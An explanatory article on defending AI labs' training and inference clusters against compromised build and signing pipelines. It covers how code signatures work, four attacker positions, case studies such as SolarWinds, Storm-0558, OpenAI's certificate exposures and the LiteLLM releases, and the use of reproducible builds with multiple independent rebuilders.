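# Protecting AI training and inference clusters from a compromised build and signing pipeline

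## How code reaches a cluster, and what a signature proves

A build and signing pipeline is a set of automated systems that turn source code into finished software and attach a cryptographic signature to mark it as approved. Most large software companies run one. At a company that develops large AI models, the pipeline supplies the programs for the company's clusters, which are groups of networked machines with accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs). The company uses these clusters to train its models and to run inference, which means answering users' requests.

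Those clusters hold the training code and the model weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Machines in a cluster will usually run any program that carries the company's signature. So an attacker who controls the pipeline may not need to break into the cluster, because the company's deployment systems will install the attacker's program and run it in the same cluster as the weights.

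### From a commit to a running process

Suppose an engineer wants a training job to save its checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given moment) more often. The engineer edits a few lines of Python and submits a commit, which is a recorded change to the source code. At Google, at least one engineer other than the author must review and approve most changes, according to *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a May 2024 description of how the company controls what runs on its cluster system, Borg. This review is usually the last time a person reads the code before it reaches the cluster.

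A continuous integration service then fetches each new version of the code, tests it and builds it automatically. The build machine first downloads the dependencies, which are the libraries and tools by other people that the program needs. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects of the sort that AI developers run in production. The stack declares 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in others for a total of 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. No lab will read all of that code, and Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes as for its own. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends pinning every dependency, which means fixing its exact version and checking that the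 download matches. Pinning stops someone from swapping the package later, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already bad.

The build machine uses the source and the dependencies to produce an artifact, a file that a build or a training run produces and a machine later loads. Here the artifact is a container image, a package that holds the program and the libraries and system files it needs. A signing service holds a secret key and uses it to sign the image. The pipeline uploads the image and its signature to a registry, a server that stores images for machines to download.

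When someone launches the job, admission control decides whether the image may start. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* lists admission policies among the protections on its research clusters, which run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling containers. At Google, the cluster's central controller makes this check before it issues the job's credentials, which the job then uses to get data from other services. A training job that passes the check has an identity that can access the storage where the checkpoints are kept.

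*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a kind of build, with the training framework, model code and datasets as inputs and the model as output. It also notes that training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in one place, and that many training libraries can load new code or data into a running job. A check made when the job starts does not cover code loaded this way.

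The signed container image for an inference server, the program that loads finished weights into accelerator memory and answers requests, reaches the cluster by the same route. When the server starts, the cluster mounts the weights, attaching the storage that holds them so that the server can read them as ordinary files. The signature on the image does not cover the weights, because they are not inside the image. The server has to read the weights to do its job, so access rules have to allow it. A malicious version that gets past admission control has every permission the genuine one has.

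The container is also only the top layer of signed software on the machine. Beneath it are the operating system, the drivers it uses to control the accelerators, and the firmware, which is software that is stored on the hardware and runs before anything else. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, describes signing for firmware, drivers and applications as separate uses, each with its own verifier. For example, the operating system may check a driver's signature, while a device's existing firmware checks an update to itself. The lower layers generally have more power than the container, so a malicious driver can often read the weights from memory however carefully the lab built the inference server.

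### What the mathematics establishes

A signature starts with a hash, a function $H$ that turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest (256 bits, for the common SHA-256). Change one bit of the file and the digest comes out different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest. A public-key signature scheme then uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on the file $f$:

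$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(f))$$

Anyone with the matching public key can hash the file they received and compute $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(f), s)$, which returns valid or invalid. It is infeasible to produce an $s$ that passes without the private key.

A certificate is a signed statement, usually from a certification authority, that ties a public key to a named owner. The verifying machine starts from a trust anchor, a key or certificate that administrators install in advance. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it on request, without letting the key leave the device.

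Verifying a signature establishes that someone used a particular private key on a particular digest. Cooper and colleagues write that a signature shows that nobody has modified the code and identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". The second claim is a little generous, because the signer's identity is an inference that is only as reliable as the protection around the key.

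$\mathrm{Verify}$ takes a public key, a digest and a signature. None of these describes the source code, the reviewer, the build machine or what the program will do when it runs. An attacker might add ten lines to the inference server that send the weights to an outside address. If the resulting image reaches the signing service with a request that looks proper, the service hashes and signs it, and the signature is exactly as valid as the one on last week's legitimate release. Cooper and colleagues mention safeguards that a company can add to the signing process, including extra checks on the code and a rule that two or more people approve each request. But verifying the signature later does not show whether anyone carried out those safeguards.

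Signing still spares a lab from having to trust every system that stores or carries its images. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, stress that a signature stays with a file through mirrors, caches and offline transfers, which a registry's security controls do not cover. If an intruder takes over the registry and replaces the inference-server image, verification fails. The lab does have to trust the few systems that build the image, sign it and set the rules for accepting it, so those become the obvious targets.

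### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker who has got into those systems might hold any of four positions:

- *Signing access*: the attacker can get the signing service to sign a chosen file but cannot copy the key.
- *Key theft*: the attacker holds a copy of the private key and can sign anywhere, unseen.
- *Builder control*: the attacker can alter what the build machine produces before the signing service signs it.
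- *Policy control*: the attacker can change the rules or trusted keys by which clusters decide what to accept.

An attacker with signing access can write a malicious inference server from scratch and get a genuine signature for it. A hardware security module doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to sign on request. But the attacker must return to the signing service for every new file. Each request can leave a record, and the attacker can't sign new files once the defender closes the access.

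Key theft removes both of those limits. The thief can sign a malicious image on a laptop months after the lab has expelled them from its network, and the image will pass verification until every machine stops accepting the key. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), which models how one compromise leads to another, treats any software or certificate signed with a compromised key as compromised. That includes files the company signed before the theft. Most of them are presumably fine, but the signature alone can no longer distinguish them from forgeries. Even the possibility of theft is enough to force a response. In May 2026, as *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) recounts, OpenAI began replacing the certificates for its consumer apps after attackers reached code repositories that contained them, although it found no sign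 of misuse. A hardware security module is worth its cost here if it keeps the key from leaving the device, because an attacker who would otherwise have stolen the key then gets only signing access.

An attacker who controls the build machine doesn't need the signing key. Even if an engineer commits legitimate code and a reviewer checks it, the build machine can add code that isn't in the source, and the signing service will sign the resulting image. This happened at the network-software company SolarWinds, where intruders planted a program on the build system that inserted malicious code during builds. The attacker may also be able to falsify the record of the build. *Threats & mitigations*, part of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification, which grades how well builds resist tampering, describes a malicious build that waits on a shared machine for someone else's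 build to begin, then swaps that build's source files. The record of the second build then lists the original, harmless files instead of the ones it used.

An attacker who controls the cluster's policy doesn't need to forge a signature. They can add their own public key to the trusted list, or exempt one group of jobs, and the cluster will then admit the malicious server according to its rules. They can restore the old rule afterwards. SLSA describes the same method in a source repository, where an administrator removes the protection on a branch, pushes a change and restores the protection to hide what they did. Google requires review for policy edits, as it does for code. Review is a sensible defence against one rogue employee, but it is weaker against someone who controls the systems that deliver the approved policy to the cluster.

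Three of these positions match threats to a signing system listed in the NIST bulletin fairly well: theft of the private key, the signing of unauthorised code, and misplaced trust in certificates or keys. Builder control fits the list less neatly, because malicious code gets signed even though every part of the signing system works as designed.

One intrusion can also give an attacker several positions. If the private key is stored in a file on the build machine, an attacker who controls that machine can also steal the key. Attackers often get in through malicious dependencies, because many package managers run a package's installation script on the machine that downloads it. In the cases SLSA lists, such scripts searched the machine for passwords and signing keys, or tampered with files that later builds would use.

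### Theft and silent alteration

An attacker may want to copy the weights or training code, or to change them without the lab noticing. Defences against copying are often useless against tampering, and vice versa.

A malicious inference server that can read model weights still needs a network path to the outside to steal them, so limits on outgoing traffic can help even after every earlier check has failed. Training code is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats the know-how behind training as an asset separate from weights, with its own scale of five security levels. A developer can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents and what staff know. The know-how is worth stealing because better algorithms greatly reduce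 the computation needed. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computation that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The build pipeline is an especially bad place for a compromise because build machines have to read source code to compile it. An attacker who controls a builder may already have the training code before any cluster has checked anything, whereas the weights normally never pass through the build machine.

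An attacker can silently alter a model without sending any data out of the cluster. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an insider who overwrites selected weights to make a model misbehave, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that one compromised Python package could quietly modify training data. A malicious inference server could change the weights only in memory, after loading them, so a later check of the files on disk would find nothing wrong. An altered training job is worse, because the only checkpoint is the corrupted one and the lab has no good copy to compare it with.

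### When producer and consumer are the same company

Most writing on software supply chains is about software that a vendor supplies to customers. A SolarWinds customer received a finished program with a valid signature, had no access to the source, and had to trust the vendor's account of how it was made. A lab that builds its own inference server owns the repository, the build machines, the signing service, the registry and the cluster. SLSA calls this first-party use the easiest case, because trust does not have to cross between organisations. The lab can require a second signature, or a matching build on a separate machine, before its clusters accept an image, and it can change the pipeline to meet that requirement without needing a vendor's agreement.

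Common ownership also helps the intruder. Someone who takes over a vendor's build system still has to deal with each customer's separate network, administrators and rules. Inside a lab, the same small team may run the build machines and write the admission policy, and may log in to both through the same identity system. An intruder who steals one administrator's credentials could then control both. Requiring a second signature adds little protection if the same login gives access to the second key.

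Like any other customer, the lab receives most drivers and firmware as files that the chip maker built and signed, often without the source code it would need to rebuild them.

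## SolarWinds and later attacks on build and signing systems

In 2020, SolarWinds' Orion software, a suite of tools for managing computer networks, ran at many large American companies and across much of the federal government. Between March and June of that year, SolarWinds released Orion updates containing a backdoor that outsiders had written.

### SolarWinds: a backdoor added during the build

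SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, traces the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. SolarWinds later reported that the attackers had access to the development environment and to internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019. They used the time for research and probably copied some of Orion's source code. The company never learned exactly how they got in, but it considers three routes most likely: an unknown flaw in another vendor's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email.

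The version of Orion that SolarWinds released in October 2019 contained changes that seem to have had no purpose except to test whether the attackers could insert code into a build. The test succeeded, and nobody noticed the changes. The attackers began inserting the backdoor, known as SUNBURST, into Orion builds on February 20, 2020.

The program that put it there, SUNSPOT, ran on a build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked in *SUNSPOT*. A scheduled task started the program whenever the server booted. Once a second, it searched the running processes for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that compiles this kind of software. When it found MSBuild, it read that process's memory to identify the project being compiled, and it did nothing unless the project was Orion. For an Orion build, it backed up one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`,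 and replaced it with a version containing SUNBURST before the compiler read it. After the compiler finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

So the altered source file existed only on the build server and only during a build. An engineer who opened the file afterward would have found the genuine one.

The attackers designed much of SUNSPOT to avoid build failures, which would have sent developers looking for the cause. Before replacing the file, SUNSPOT compared the original's hash with a stored value, so that it replaced only the exact version the attackers had prepared for. It also checked the hash of the replacement, in case a decryption error had corrupted it. The inserted code turned off compiler warnings around itself so that no unfamiliar warning would appear in the build log. The attackers also built in a way to make SUNSPOT finish any replacement in progress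 before exiting, because killing it partway through could have left a tampered file behind.

SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers through its normal update process, according to the computer crime news site Krebs on Security (2021). *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) identifies the infected component as a digitally signed Orion plugin. The training organisation SANS (2020) noted that the malware had come from SolarWinds' own servers with a valid certificate in the company's name.

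This is builder control, and it got past every check SolarWinds and its customers had in place. Code review couldn't catch it because the attackers never changed the source repository. The build succeeded without odd warnings, and the signing system received the file from the usual build machine. Customers' machines correctly verified the signature and installed the update.

A build server that starts each job from a clean image might have helped, because SUNSPOT relied on staying installed between builds. A second build elsewhere, to compare with the first, might also have helped. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way.

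#### How far it spread

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, though many news stories counted everyone who downloaded it as a victim. Some customers never installed the update. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. In a sample of DNS data (records of which internet addresses machines looked up), only a very small proportion of the servers that could reach the internet showed any activity with the attackers' control server. Some suspicion of the estimate is reasonable because SolarWinds is assessing its own breach, but the company says that US government estimates agree.

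Some customers installed the backdoor, which had a valid signature, but were protected because a simple network restriction kept their server offline.

According to Krebs on Security, the attackers installed a second piece of malware on networks they wanted to explore further, and investigators found it at the US departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, among others.

#### How it came to light

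FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the attack. Attackers had used the Orion backdoor to enter its network and take sensitive tools, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, 2020, and FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made it public the next day. FireEye's researchers later attributed the attack to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

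By then the attackers had been gone for six months, having removed their code from the build environment in June. SolarWinds later found two earlier customer support cases that were probably related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the backdoor. Their failure is understandable, because the file came from SolarWinds with a valid signature, and the source code in the repository would have looked fine too.

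### Storm-0558: forged tokens from a stolen key

The SolarWinds attackers did not take the signing key, but in 2023 a different group had a copy of a signing key. That group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and which has links to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts in May and June of that year. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account.

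The stolen key signed access tokens rather than software. When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system gives their browser a token, a short signed message that identifies them. The mail server checks the signature and, if it is valid, opens that person's mailbox. Tokens are signed using the same mathematics as programs. Anyone who holds the private key can create a token for any user the key covers, without a password or a login.

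Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years after that date. Microsoft replaced keys automatically in its business identity system, but manually and rarely in the older consumer system. In 2021, a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for aging keys that were still in use.

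That should have exposed only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and it hadn't properly updated the software libraries that applications used to tell the two kinds apart. The business mail system therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Together, both mistakes let Storm-0558 open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, anywhere in the world.

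The second mistake is also possible in AI clusters. A lab might have one key for signing research images and another for images that may run next to production weights. If the admission check verifies only that a trusted key signed the image, and not which one, someone who steals the research key can sign images that run next to production weights.

#### A paid log and a custom alert

Microsoft didn't notice the forged tokens. Its signing system wasn't involved in making them, so they could only be detected where they were used.

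The State Department paid for a licence that included a detailed log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security team had written a custom alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries. The alert had produced false alarms before, but when it fired in June 2023, the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Most other victims had no such log. The Commerce Department, for example, could see only what happened after Microsoft switched the logging on, and Microsoft could not supply the earlier records.

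For the first ten days, Microsoft assumed that the attackers, Storm-0558, had stolen passwords or devices. It then noticed that their tokens were signed with a key that should no longer have been in use. No legitimate system was using the key, so after Microsoft invalidated it, any further attempt to use it had to come from the attackers. Storm-0558 tried to make new tokens, failed, and went back to phishing.

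#### How the key got out

Nobody outside the group is known to have learned how it obtained the signing key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, which ranged as far as an insider who copied the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the signing system.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the attackers got the key. It said a crashed system had saved a copy of its memory containing the key, and the attackers had found that copy during a 2021 intrusion into the corporate network. By November Microsoft had told the Board that this was inaccurate, because it had never found such a file containing the key. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Storm-0558 did break into the network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer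 whose company Microsoft had bought, and looked for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key. The Board also lists as unresolved whether the group took other keys at the same time.

Microsoft had far more security staff than any AI lab, but after nine months of investigation it still didn't know how or when its key was stolen. A plan that relies on detecting key theft will probably fail. Short-lived keys are likely to work better because they limit the damage even if no one notices the theft.

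### OpenAI: two exposures of signing certificates

Microsoft could invalidate its stolen key within days because it ran the servers that checked the signatures. OpenAI had a harder time in 2026, when it twice had to replace signing certificates that users' computers relied on.

The first case began with Axios, a widely used third-party library for developers. On March 31 attackers published a malicious version of it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job in its signing process for Mac apps downloaded this version and ran it. The job had access to the certificate and other material that OpenAI used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and its Atlas browser. (A certificate on its own is public. What matters is the private key that goes with it.)

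OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate. It attributes this to the sequence in which the malicious code ran and the job received the certificate, and to other mitigating factors that it doesn't list. It still treated the certificate as compromised, which seems right because the certificate's safety had depended on lucky timing.

It blames a misconfigured workflow, with two specific faults:

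- The job referred to one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code. A commit hash would have fixed the exact version.
- The job had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore any version published too recently.

Neither fix is exotic, and the first is ordinary pinning.

The second case came six weeks later, through another open-source library, TanStack. This time the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers then got into some of the internal source repositories those employees could access and took what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS and iOS, and OpenAI lists its Android signing keys as affected too. After the Axios case, the company had started rolling out protections that included a minimum release age, but these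 two devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which would have blocked the malicious package.

The attackers used two ordinary employee accounts to reach a place where somebody had left signing keys for four platforms. They had not broken into a signing system.

In both cases, OpenAI reported no evidence that attackers had reached user data or its intellectual property, or had altered its software. It reviewed everything Apple had approved under the old certificates and found nothing unexpected. These certificates cover consumer apps, and nothing in either account suggests that they would get a program admitted to a training or inference cluster.

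#### Why revocation took weeks

OpenAI announced the Axios exposure on April 10 and said it would revoke the old certificate on May 8. After the TanStack attack, it announced on May 13 that revocation would follow on June 12. A month is a long time to keep trusting a key that an attacker may have, and OpenAI gives the same explanation for both delays.

By default, a Mac blocks an app that lacks notarisation, an approval that Apple issues after the developer submits the app, even if the app has a valid developer signature. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop any new notarisation under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but a Mac would have refused to open it unless the user overrode the warning. Revoking the certificate immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of the genuine apps, so OpenAI gave people time to update and said it would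 revoke sooner if it saw any misuse.

That is a sensible trade-off for an app on millions of laptops. A lab, by contrast, controls every machine that verifies its signatures, so it doesn't have to wait for users to update. But it has no outside company like Apple to provide a second check. Unless the lab has built its own second approval step that the stolen key can't satisfy, the attacker can keep using the key while the lab re-signs its images and restarts its jobs.

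### LiteLLM: two hijacked releases

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call AI models from many providers through one interface. It is common in AI systems and has been downloaded more than 480 million times. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of it twice, the second time through a release process that the company behind it had rebuilt after the first attack.

#### March: a stolen upload token

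LiteLLM's build pipeline ran a security scanner called Trivy. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, an analysis by the software security company JFrog, found that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum. When attackers published a malicious Trivy release, the pipeline fetched and ran it. According to a Python security advisory that Openwall (2026) circulated on its mailing list, the malicious scanner exposed an API token, which someone used to upload two new versions of LiteLLM.

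On March 24 those versions were uploaded directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker appears to have bypassed the official release workflow. The project's source repository contained no malicious code. Both versions searched the machines they ran on for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes access tokens, and sent what they found to a lookalike web address.

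PyPI accepted the upload because the token was valid, and no signature check blocked it. LiteLLM began signing its container images only after this attack. An outside user noticed the problem and posted a public warning, which readers of the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* were soon trying to confirm. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build pinned its dependencies.

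LiteLLM then downloaded each of its earlier releases and compared the contents with the corresponding commit in its repository. All of them matched. If this comparison had been running automatically on March 24, the two malicious versions would have failed it immediately.

#### October: a signed release

The company rebuilt its pipeline in response. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for security scans, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on container images. The company also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a particular automated workflow, so there is no long-lived upload token to steal. These changes closed the route the attackers had used in March.

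*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that in May an employee accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company quickly spotted the mistake, removed the file and put the key on a list for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

On October 10 an attacker used that key to enter the agent platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code, which is kept there. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had no limits on what it could do. The attacker used the stolen token to run jobs that collected other secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

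The attacker now wanted the release system to fetch its code from a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. They first tried to get the change approved normally, but failed because few people could approve changes to that repository. So on October 21 they used the owner's token to switch the protection off.

A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, so any second engineer could approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

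The company's own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malware, according to LiteLLM (2026). The attacker gained signing access without needing the signing key, by changing the rules of the release system. This resembles policy control, but in the producer's pipeline rather than in the checks that a customer's machines make. The March hardening may explain why the October malware had a valid signature, because with no upload token to steal, the attacker had to go through the pipeline, which signed what it published.

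LiteLLM should have kept the physical device, but Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have relaxed or removed that rule as well. A two-person rule is only as strong as the protection on the setting that turns it on. The October version of the rule was even weaker because it counted tokens, and one person can hold two.

#### Two hours of exposure

The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). By then the attacker had deleted the records of the release jobs. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The infected container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry.

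The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM upload (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. As of late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

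A minimum release age of even one day would have protected a lab from both LiteLLM attacks, but not from SUNBURST, which customers ran for months before anyone found it. The setting depends on someone else installing the bad version first and noticing that it is malicious.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity for each release, so there is no stored key for an attacker to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the real pipeline signed it.

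### Evidence about frontier labs

No attacker is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights through a compromised build or signing pipeline. OpenAI's two incidents come closest, and they seem to have resulted in some stolen credentials and many apps being re-signed.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but weaker evidence than it would be for software that thousands of strangers install. Intruders were in SolarWinds' systems for almost two years before the company knew. Microsoft learned of the forged tokens from a customer, and outsiders raised the alarm in both LiteLLM attacks. All of these companies had users who could examine what they received and report problems. Nobody outside a lab gets a copy of its internal inference server image, so if an attacker tampered with that image during the build, as SUNSPOT did with Orion, the lab would have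 to catch it alone.

| Case | Position gained | Result of the signature check | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Builder control | Valid: SolarWinds signed the altered build itself | FireEye, a customer, investigated a breach of its own network |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Key theft, by an unknown route | Valid: the forged tokens carried a genuine Microsoft key's signature | The State Department's custom alert on mailbox logs |
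| OpenAI and Axios, March 2026 | Malicious code in the signing job; possible key theft, which OpenAI thinks unlikely | No known forgery | OpenAI identified its exposure to a widely reported attack |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | Access to repositories that held signing keys; possible key theft | No known forgery | OpenAI observed malicious activity in its repositories |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A stolen upload token, outside the build pipeline | No signature to check: a valid token was enough | An outside user's public warning |
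| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Signing access, through changed release rules | Valid for the container images: the real pipeline signed them | A researcher at Upwind reported it |

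## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

A lab can detect that a build was tampered with by building the same source again on a machine the attacker doesn't control and comparing the two files. This works only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files, which often takes some effort.

### What counts as reproducible

The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* page calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts" from the same source code, build environment and build instructions. The environment includes dependency versions, configuration flags and any environment variables that affect the build. The software's publisher decides which of these matter and which output files must be identical, usually leaving out build logs.

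In other words, the artifact $f$ has to be a function of three declared inputs and of nothing else:

$$f = \mathrm{Build}(\text{source}, \text{environment}, \text{instructions})$$

A publisher could easily meet this requirement by declaring a very long list of inputs, but then few people could repeat the build. The project recommends keeping the list short.

### Why honest builds differ

Undeclared inputs get into a build in mundane ways.

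| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the program or its archive | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that many tools read instead of the clock, to the date of the commit |
| File order | Disks list files in no fixed order, and sorting rules vary with a machine's language settings | Sort every list of files under one fixed language setting |
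| Paths | The compiler records the directory it worked in, to help with debugging | Use the same directory everywhere, or tell the compiler to leave it out |
| Parallelism | The build divides its work by the number of processor cores, and the parts can finish in any order | Fix the number of parallel jobs and join the parts in a set order |
| Unpinned dependencies | Today's download is a newer version than last week's | Record the exact version and hash of every dependency, including build tools |
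| Random numbers | A build step draws random values and stores them in the program | Use a fixed seed, or turn the feature off |
| Embedded signatures | The signing service writes its signature into the file, and a rebuilder has no key to do the same | Compare the files before signing, or store the signature separately |

The main cause of mismatches between a rebuild and the original depends on how much the original builder recorded about the build environment. The talk *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) covers Debian, a widely used Linux distribution. Its list of common causes emphasizes timestamps and puts them ahead of build paths. Version differences cause Debian less trouble because it saves a record of the build environment with every package.

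Public registries such as PyPI keep no such record. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) traced mismatches between the original and rebuilt copies of 134 packages from four registries to 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47 of them, and timestamps for only 18. The Python package tidesurf, for example, differed because its original build used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that generates C code, and the rebuild fetched 3.2.6.

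A list of pinned versions can also be wrong. Matthew Suozzo works on OSS Rebuild, a Google project that rebuilds open-source packages. In the talk *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything*, Suozzo calls dependency manifests "convenient fictions", because the version they name is often not the one the build downloads. OSS Rebuild therefore records the build's network traffic to see what the build downloaded.

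### The k-of-n rule

For a lab, the whole procedure could go like this:

1. The lab writes a manifest for each release. It contains the build instructions and the SHA-256 digests of the source, the compiler, the base image and every dependency.
2. Each of $n$ rebuilders fetches these inputs, checks them against the manifest, and builds without network access.
3. Each rebuilder hashes its result and signs a short statement that links the manifest's digest to the artifact's digest.
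4. Before starting an image, the cluster hashes it, and accepts it only if at least $k$ different rebuilders have signed that digest.

Suppose an attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ rebuilders under a $k$-of-$n$ rule. They can get a malicious image accepted if $m \geq k$, and they can block every release if fewer than $k$ honest rebuilders remain ($n - m < k$). To prevent both, a lab needs $k \geq m + 1$ and $n \geq k + m$, which means at least $2m + 1$ rebuilders. A 2-of-3 rule tolerates one compromised rebuilder. A 2-of-2 rule needs one fewer rebuilder and also keeps the malicious image out, but one compromised or broken rebuilder can halt deployment.

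Under this rule, an attacker who steals the image signing key also needs statements from $k$ rebuilders to get an image accepted. An attacker who controls the policy can still get around this requirement by setting $k$ to 1.

The arithmetic assumes that rebuilders fail independently, but a shared administrator login would give an intruder $m = n$. Shared caches can also remove this independence. According to SLSA, the attackers in the TanStack attack of May 2026 planted malicious code in a cache that the project's release job later used. A rebuilder with its own infrastructure wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so its output would have differed from the released package.

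People have begun to require that independent builds match. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announced a tool for Debian that refuses to install a package unless "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders" have reproduced it. Users can exempt packages that don't yet reproduce, but kpcyrd's example, the Linux kernel, is a worrying package to exempt. The DevGuard software project builds its container images on both GitHub's servers and a separately hosted GitLab system, then compares the digests (summarised in Reproducible Builds, 2026).

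Debian can invite strangers to rebuild its packages because the source is public. An AI lab has to keep its training code private, so its rebuilders must be internal. That makes them harder to keep independent, and each one is another machine from which an intruder could steal the source. The added risk is probably worth taking for the inference server, which runs right next to the weights. For the most valuable training code, the benefit and the risk are more evenly balanced, and a lab might reasonably settle for two well-guarded rebuilders instead of five ordinary ones.

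### An example with two builders

In the earlier inference server example, suppose the manifest's digest is `51c0` (real digests are much longer). The lab has two builders, A and B, and a 2-of-2 rule. An attacker has planted a program like SUNSPOT on builder A, where it swaps a source file after A has checked the source against the manifest.

| Situation | Digest from A | Digest from B | What happens at the cluster |
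|---|---|---|---|
| Both builders are clean | `9f3a` | `9f3a` | The clean image starts |
| A has the implant | `e7b2` | `9f3a` | Neither image starts |
| Both have the same implant | `e7b2` | `e7b2` | The malicious image starts |
| Both use the same poisoned dependency | `c48d` | `c48d` | The malicious image starts |

If only A has the implant, the cluster receives two properly signed statements with different digests for manifest `51c0`. It can't tell which is right, so an engineer has to investigate, for example with diffoscope, which unpacks both files and shows where they differ. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a clean third builder would also produce `9f3a`, so the clean image could start while engineers examined A.

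A mismatch between builds is a useful alarm only if it is rare. The documentation for rebuilderd, the program that many Debian and Arch Linux rebuilders run, warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an unrepeatable build process than from an attack. If a lab makes 100 builds a day and 5% of them mismatch for innocent reasons, someone has to investigate five false alarms a day and will soon start retrying the builds without investigating.

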